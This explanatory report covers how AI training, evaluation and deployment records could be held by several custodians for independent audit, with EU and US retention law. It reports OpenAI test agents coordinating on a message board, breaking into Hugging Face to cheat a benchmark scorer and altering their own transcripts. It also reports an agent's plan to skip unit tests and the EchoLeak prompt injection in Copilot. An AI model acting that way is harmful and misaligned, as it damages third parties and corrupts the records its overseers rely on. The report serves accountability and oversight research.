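# Keeping AI training and evaluation records open to independent auditors without a single custodian

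## Which records AI audits need, and what a single custodian can do to them

In an AI audit, a person or body outside the developer examines how a model was made, how it performed in tests or what it did in use. The auditor was not present for any of this and works from records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the most capable systems, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The developer usually holds the only complete copy of that information, which makes it a single custodian, a party that can withhold, alter, destroy or disclose the records on its own. Auditors see only the records that the developer has kept and agrees to show.

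The alternative is shared custody, in which several organisations hold the records together and none can read, withhold or destroy anything alone. Cryptographers developed most of the necessary techniques decades ago, and researchers have built prototypes of some of them for AI training. No frontier developer has announced that it keeps its records this way.

### Training logs, evaluation records and deployment telemetry

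A training log starts with a data manifest, which lists the datasets used in a run and their versions. The configuration holds settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds needed to repeat the run's random choices. The loss curve plots the model's prediction error during training, and checkpoints are saved states from which the developer can resume or replay the run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds the exact version of the training code, the software environment, the type of processor and the start and end times. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes also recording approvals, including who agreed to start a large run and who waived a rule about a data source.

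Training records let an auditor investigate why a model behaves as it does. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Several changes to training had each looked beneficial, and the company suspected that they did harm in combination. To test that explanation, an outsider would need the log of each change, the user feedback behind it, and checkpoints from before and after. Checkpoints also have a more routine use. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the version that passed the safety tests with the version released to customers, to confirm that they are the same model.

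Auditors use evaluation records to check whether a published score is credible. These records include the prompts, the transcripts of what the model did, the code that scored the transcripts, and the runs that the developer discarded. Benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, typically report only pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that shortcuts can inflate such a score and that a good score can hide dangerous actions. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which a pass mark would not reveal. Auditors also need the discarded runs because a developer who runs a test ten times and publishes only the best result can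 make a misleading claim even if every published transcript is genuine.

Deployment telemetry is the data that a developer records while a released or internally used model runs, such as requests, outputs, tool calls and safety alerts. Auditors need it to find out what happened in a particular case, and why. For example, EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot's underlying model to disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories don't explain how or why the agent complied. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or it may have identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To decide between these explanations, Ezell and colleagues want the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate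 prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They also want the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

Auditors can answer such questions only if the telemetry is detailed enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether the system logs only metadata or the full content, which events are not captured automatically, and who can read, query or export the logs. For EchoLeak, metadata would show that Copilot processed an email at a certain minute, but only the full content would include the hidden instruction.

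Ezell and colleagues sort the same material by what an investigator can do with it, into three categories that don't match the stages of a model's life. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of all the software around it. System documentation and access covers design documents, change logs, settings and, if the incident is serious enough, the ability to rerun the same model version. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, their versions, whose credentials it used, and the tools' state before and after. Deployment telemetry supplies the activity logs and much of the tool information, while training logs and evaluation records supply most of the documentation.

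Sorting the records this way matches evidence to causes. A change log can reveal a fault in how the developer built the system, while a user's prompt or a web page can reveal a fault in the circumstances. Reasoning traces and action logs bear on both, and also on errors in how the agent read its task and decided what to do, though Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. Tool information can settle questions that the model's own output leaves open. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators can use the identity behind each tool call to tell careless account management from a deliberate attempt to get around access controls. Telemetry also has an advantage over the other records, because a second account of the same event may exist outside the developer's control. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points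 out that the company running the agent and the company providing the tool could each keep a log.

### Integrity, completeness, availability and confidentiality

A developer that calls its records secure may be referring to any of four properties, and a record can have three of them without the fourth.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since a given moment. The standard tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same one. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype for small training jobs, stores hashes of the data and the model during training, and a verifier later recalculates and compares them. A digital signature links a file to an identity. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can forge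 it without the secret key. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* combines the two. The developer signs its claims about a training run and ties them to the hash of the resulting model, so that nobody can pass them off as claims about another model.

Hashes and signatures do not restrain a custodian that holds the file, the hash and the signing key. It can edit a transcript so that a failed test reads as a pass, calculate a new hash and sign again. An engineer who reruns a script over old results can do the same by accident. Careful reading is a poor defence against such changes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each of 115 records of coding agents at work. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three,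 flagged 37% of the altered copies.

A record is complete if it contains everything it should. A hash can't show this, because a record with half its contents missing still has a valid hash. Dai and colleagues made a coding tool called aider leave the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The tool sealed each record with a chain of hashes, and all 28 records passed verification.

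The same team also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three together, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Run unmodified with one vendor's model, it rejected replies in this way, or over an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs. The researchers noticed only because they kept a separate log of the traffic outside the program. Of 365 unaltered records that they compared with the outside log, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's. Nothing in the records themselves showed which ones were misleading, and none of the sixteen agent frameworks that the team inspected keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

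A developer can leave a whole training run out of its records, not just a tool call. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. At the second level, which they set as the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors can catch cherry-picked test results but not an undisclosed run. For the higher levels, they propose compute accounting, which means reconciling the computing power a company used with the work it has declared. Sharing custody cannot replace this because custody begins after someone has written the record, so even seven custodians could faithfully preserve a transcript that is missing a tool call.

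Availability means that an authorised auditor can obtain a usable record when it is needed. It is distinct from integrity, as *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training by replaying parts of it, illustrates. Its published archive lists 172 large checkpoint and state files by location and hash, but does not include the files. Anyone who obtains the files can use the hashes to confirm that they are the right ones, but no one can rebuild the files from the hashes.

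A custodian can make records unavailable by refusing, stalling or deleting. It can also do so by mistake, as OpenAI did in the copyright suit brought by The New York Times and the Daily News. OpenAI had given the publishers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data, and the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search since 1 November, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the contents of one machine. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, reports the publishers' claim that they lost a week's worth of search results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, citing court documents, says they had to redo weeks of work. Nobody in these accounts alleges that the deletion was intentional. The lost findings were the publishers' own work, stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled.

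Routine deletion can do as much damage. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's normal retention schedule deletes the key conversations before the investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues list short or zero retention among the real obstacles to investigating incidents.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the record. Encryption provides it by scrambling a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Whoever holds the key can leak everything, and a stolen password or a badly configured folder can expose it even if the keyholder means no harm. A leak can do serious damage because a checkpoint contains the model itself, telemetry contains what users typed, and transcripts of adversarial tests contain attacks that worked. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research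 stolen.

Developers have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, although caution is also convenient for them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that even ordinary access through a programming interface can let an outsider extract training data or copy a model's abilities, and it treats the extent of auditors' access as an open question. Some audit methods require extensive access. For example, the replay in *ReplayAudit* currently shows the auditor the checkpoints and data batches for the stretch of training being tested.

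Extra copies protect a record against deletion, but each readable copy is another place from which it can leak. Encrypting all the copies under one key makes the key holder a single custodian again. If the holder refuses to cooperate or loses the key, auditors cannot read any of the copies.

### Seven custodians, any four of whom can open the records

A threshold scheme removes the single keyholder. Software splits the key into n shares, one for each custodian. Any t shares together can open the record, and fewer than t reveal nothing about the key. This arrangement is written "t of n" and is generally called committee custody.

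Suppose a developer's records are held by seven separate organisations that it does not control, and any four of them can together open the records. The developer keeps its own working copy, so its engineers can still use the records, but shared custody does not stop a leak from inside the company. If three custodians lose their shares, go bankrupt or refuse to answer, the other four can still open the records for an auditor. Three custodians cannot read the records in secret, but four can, and four can also block any audit by refusing to take part. A higher threshold makes secret reading harder and audits easier to block. At six of seven, secret reading would take six conspirators, but two refusals would block an audit.

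When the developer creates a record, it calculates a commitment, a short value (usually a hash) that fixes the record's content without revealing it. It lodges the commitment with a witness, an outside party that signs or stores it so that the developer cannot later substitute another. The developer then encrypts the record and applies an erasure code, which splits the file into pieces so that some of them are enough to restore the whole. Each custodian receives one piece and one share of the key, and any four custodians hold enough of both to recover the record. When an authorised auditor requests a record, at least four custodians check the request and release what they hold. The auditor rebuilds the file, decrypts it and compares its hash with the commitment. Between requests, someone has to test that the pieces still exist and that four shares still open a file, because a custodian may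 not know that it has lost its piece.

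## What outside investigators obtain when the developer holds the records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI held nearly all the evidence they needed, so the case shows how an investigation works with a single custodian.

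### Six days at OpenAI

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

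On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, although METR had included all three in an earlier post on what such an investigation could cover. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

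OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software store behind the message board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI said agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and kept compromising its infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine this earlier or later activity.

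The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff collected it. They also interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators originally planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen them, and learned during a second visit on 5 and 6 August that staff had searched for terms connected with the steps of the intrusion. Their second draft noted that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts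 chosen by a simpler rule, which included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

The larger set allowed the investigators to correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had taken a name that recurred in the messages for a phase of some joint project. On the third visit they found out that it referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

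The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself, which they could check against the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had short gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity itself. This is better evidence of completeness than a developer's assurance. However, OpenAI supplied both records, and the check could not reveal an event missing from both.

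The investigators could not fully confirm that the records were intact. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The alterations that the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Agents might also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained permissions that probably made it feasible to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

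Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and three people could not read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. In an early draft of one chart, it left out a large amount of data. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

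OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The company also removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

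The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice extended the work after they raised problems with the data. A company set on hiding something could easily have found an excuse to stop after the first visit. METR also disclosed that, while drafting, the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected their judgement calls about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

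Critics argue from the same facts that the investigated party set the terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* lists the limits: three researchers, six days, seven agreed questions, no use of the main model, and OpenAI's right to redact. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was formerly a US science envoy for AI, made the argument more generally to Reuters in October 2026. Without standards, she said, the labs could control the access that evaluators depend on, which would give the labs leverage over what gets reported.

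The available evidence suggests that OpenAI behaved well, but the quality of the investigation depended on its willingness to do so. If OpenAI had not offered a third visit, the investigators would have had to publish from the 285 transcripts with a warning, because they had no power to demand the rest.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

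The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Redaction is harder to settle because the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Reuters saw an existing contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

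Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

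On 15 October, Anthropic gave METR much better terms than those Reuters had described. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

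METR's next publication about Anthropic came out on 5 November but resulted from an earlier agreement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it is separate from METR's probe into the year's hacking incidents. The assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

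Under that agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

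Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would have given competitors a roadmap and worsened the risks METR was studying. The argument has some merit, since the report was about the danger of AI development going too fast, but withholding the details also protects a commercial advantage.

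METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redaction. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Disclosing redactions is a useful safeguard, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement of what matters. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several companies, the evaluators decided case by case whether a removed passage was relevant to their conclusions, and they called these decisions subjective. Some details that supported key claims were removed without notice to the reader. METR also wrote in the report that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced how it designed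 the process.

### How much access different audits call for

Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels that can serve as a standard for comparing these arrangements. Each level adds to the access provided by the one below it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, its reasoning text, written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
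| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, some training data, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, all training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; deception that compromises the monitoring |
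| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs across the whole infrastructure that reveal tampering, model weights, deployment settings, facilities at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit into one row. The investigators read raw records and interviewed staff, as second-level auditors would, but they had six days instead of months and studied one incident, not the company. A second-level auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. OpenAI designed the search that produced the first 285 transcripts, and the investigators found out what the search was only by asking.

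In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at the first level and could reach the second by mid-2026. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if developers and funders invested heavily in the techniques. They very roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit around $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

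They also propose remedies for a company that withholds records. Auditors would draw their own random samples of the logs and compare private documents with public ones. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Independent mediators would settle disputes about what the company has to show. These procedures would discourage withholding, but the company would still hold the records.

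*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) measures how much each kind of access contributes to an audit in three tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how far it could see into the model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). Access to a classifier's internals reduced the estimate's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditing network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the quantity is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate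 by sending more queries.

The results were different when the auditor had to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another input. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the classifier's decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Its score rose by 0.08 when it could see the raw number behind each decision, and rose further, in steps, when it could see the internal layers.

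In the remaining task, the auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor scored an average of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Even with full access and all the data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not trained on.

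The researchers conclude that auditors and companies have some room to negotiate, because more data can partly make up for less access in some tasks. But none of the experiments varied access to logs, and the paper mentions deployment logs and internal documentation only as possible extensions. The transcripts in the lie detection task came from a research benchmark, so the auditor never had to work with transcripts that a developer had selected or edited. The results therefore can't show how much the investigation at OpenAI would have lost without the third visit.

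### Which of these problems shared custody could address

If OpenAI's systems had deposited each transcript with seven outside custodians soon after the agent finished, and had lodged a commitment with a witness, the investigators could have counted the commitments on the first day and known how many transcripts existed. With a right to search the whole set, they could have chosen their own search terms instead of receiving OpenAI's selection. They could have checked OpenAI's claim that it had redacted nothing by comparing the hash of each transcript with the commitment. Regular copies of the message board, deposited in the same way, would have shown whether anyone changed the earlier messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

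Shared custody could also help with the redactions at Anthropic. The evidence would stay confidential, but if the custodians held the data that METR saw, a second authorised auditor could check METR's estimate without relying on Anthropic to have kept the data or to produce it again. The unreleased model at OpenAI is a harder case because, even if custodians preserved a copy, an investigator would need suitable hardware and a secure place to run it. OpenAI also had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company.

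The scope of an investigation depends on the authority investigators are given. If the agreement ends on 13 July, the custodians have no grounds to release the records of 14 July, even if they hold them. A contract that limits investigators to publishing thirty quotations binds them wherever the files are stored, and a developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose ones that accept such a contract. Evaluators would need better contracts, or a statute that gives them wider rights, to see or publish more.

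Shared custody would not have restored the short stretches that some transcripts lost when the agents' working environments restarted, or undone the agents' own alterations. It also would not have reduced the amount of evidence, so three people would still have needed an AI model to read most of it, even with every transcript available on the first day.

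## What the law requires developers to keep and to hand over

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to keep documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, and to give both to public authorities on request. An outside auditor acting alone has no right to obtain them. American law requires less. California makes the largest developers publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and a bill in Congress would make them submit to audits. None of these measures requires a developer to place its records with several custodians.

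### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act is strictest about high-risk systems. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, these include systems for recruitment, biometric identification, education and migration control. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is called the deployer.

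For ten years after a system goes on the market, Article 18 requires its provider to keep the technical documentation, the records of its quality management, its declaration that the system complies with the Act, and any decisions by outside assessors. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. Annex IV includes test logs and signed test reports in the technical documentation, so the ten-year rule applies to them.

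Articles 19 and 26(6) cover the logs that a system automatically generates as it runs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Data-protection law can change that period, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The log period is easy to confuse with the ten-year period, and *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) corrects an earlier draft that had applied ten years to everything.

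Providers have considerable freedom over what to log. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A recruitment system could probably comply without saving the full text of each prompt, which investigators often need.

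Article 12 also doesn't require logs that reveal tampering. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. These include tamper-evident logs, but the paper cites an auditing manual from ISACA, a professional association, for that check. A provider could meet the retention rule by keeping an ordinary, editable log file for six months.

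Under Article 21, a provider must give a national authority the documentation and the logs when the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep them confidential.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. According to the law's recitals, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

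The rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A recruitment tool for private employers that went on sale in 2026 might therefore never come under the log rules if its maker does not significantly change the design.

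### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, and those rules already apply. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested the model and record the evaluation results. It must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, Article 55 also requires providers to document adversarial testing and report serious incidents.

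These articles require a description of the training and testing, but not the training logs, checkpoints or test transcripts. They also set no retention period for the provider. A ten-year period appears only in Article 54, which applies to the representative that a non-EU provider must appoint in the EU.

The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Signing is voluntary, and providers can rely on the Code to show they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after release and their records of serious incidents for at least five years. An incident file may contain raw logs, but most test runs don't lead to a reportable incident.

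The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to check compliance. That phrase is broad enough to include test transcripts, but it doesn't require a provider to have kept them. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

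If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model and had no such power to demand access.

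Article 92 might not have helped them either. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and that model had not been released. The same exclusion probably covers most of the transcripts, and a security benchmark isn't among the Act's high-risk uses in any case. The Act is therefore weakest for models that a company is still testing internally.

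### Inspections and orders to retain records

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Under the text on EUR-Lex, officials can inspect a company remotely or enter its premises in the EU, examine its data, take copies and seal its records during the inspection. The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

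Of these powers, the one in Article 75a(6) may be the most useful to an auditor. It lets the AI Office order a company to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance. An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the six-month minimum doesn't apply to its logs, but a retention order could. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not these powers.

A retention order can only preserve records that still exist, so the AI Office has to issue it before the company deletes them on its normal schedule. An inspection is limited in the same way, because the company will have held the only copy of the records for weeks or months before a public authority can get one. The Act also lets the AI Office use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act, so the Office could not simply pass the files to a researcher studying a different question.

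### American laws, bills and promises

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, focuses on what developers must publish. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the published documents, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

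SB 53 goes further than the EU Act in requiring large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary can alert the state to a problem with an unreleased model, but SB 53 does not require the developer to keep the transcripts the assessment is based on.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. What developers will have to keep may therefore differ from what the June version required, but that version shows how a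 legislature could write such a duty.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 were mainly about who checks AI systems. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of the largest AI companies. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Companies would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

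Compulsory audits would give auditors a standing that METR lacked at OpenAI. Auditors would still need the records behind a company's safety protocols to judge whether it follows them, so a requirement to undergo audits works best alongside a requirement to keep those records.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to force a company to hand over a log.

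The table sets out the retention duties for the EU rules, the Code and SB 53.

| Instrument | Which records | For how long | Who may demand them | Who else must hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk documentation | Technical documentation, including test logs; quality records; assessors' decisions | 10 years after release | National authorities | The EU representative of a non-EU provider holds the technical documentation |
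| AI Act, high-risk automatic logs | Events that the system records as it runs | As long as suits the purpose, at least 6 months | National authorities | Nobody, though the deployer keeps any logs it controls |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Account of training and testing; evaluation results; for systemic-risk models, adversarial tests and serious incidents | No period for the provider; 10 years for the representative's copy of the technical documentation | The Commission, including its AI Office; national authorities | The EU representative of a non-EU provider holds the technical documentation |
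| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Earlier versions of model documentation; serious incident records | 10 years after release; at least 5 years | The AI Office, through its powers under the Act | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years | No separate right of inspection; the attorney general can sue over breaches | Nobody |

### A request in month nine for the logs of month one

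Suppose a company tests a model in January 2028 and releases it the same month as part of its own recruitment tool. In September, an auditor asks for the January logs. The EU's rules for high-risk AI in recruitment will already apply by then.

If the auditor works for a national authority, the company must hand over the logs of the January tests, because they are part of the technical documentation and the company has to keep them until January 2038. The Act does not specify how detailed a test log must be, so a company might offer a list of scores when the auditor hoped for full transcripts.

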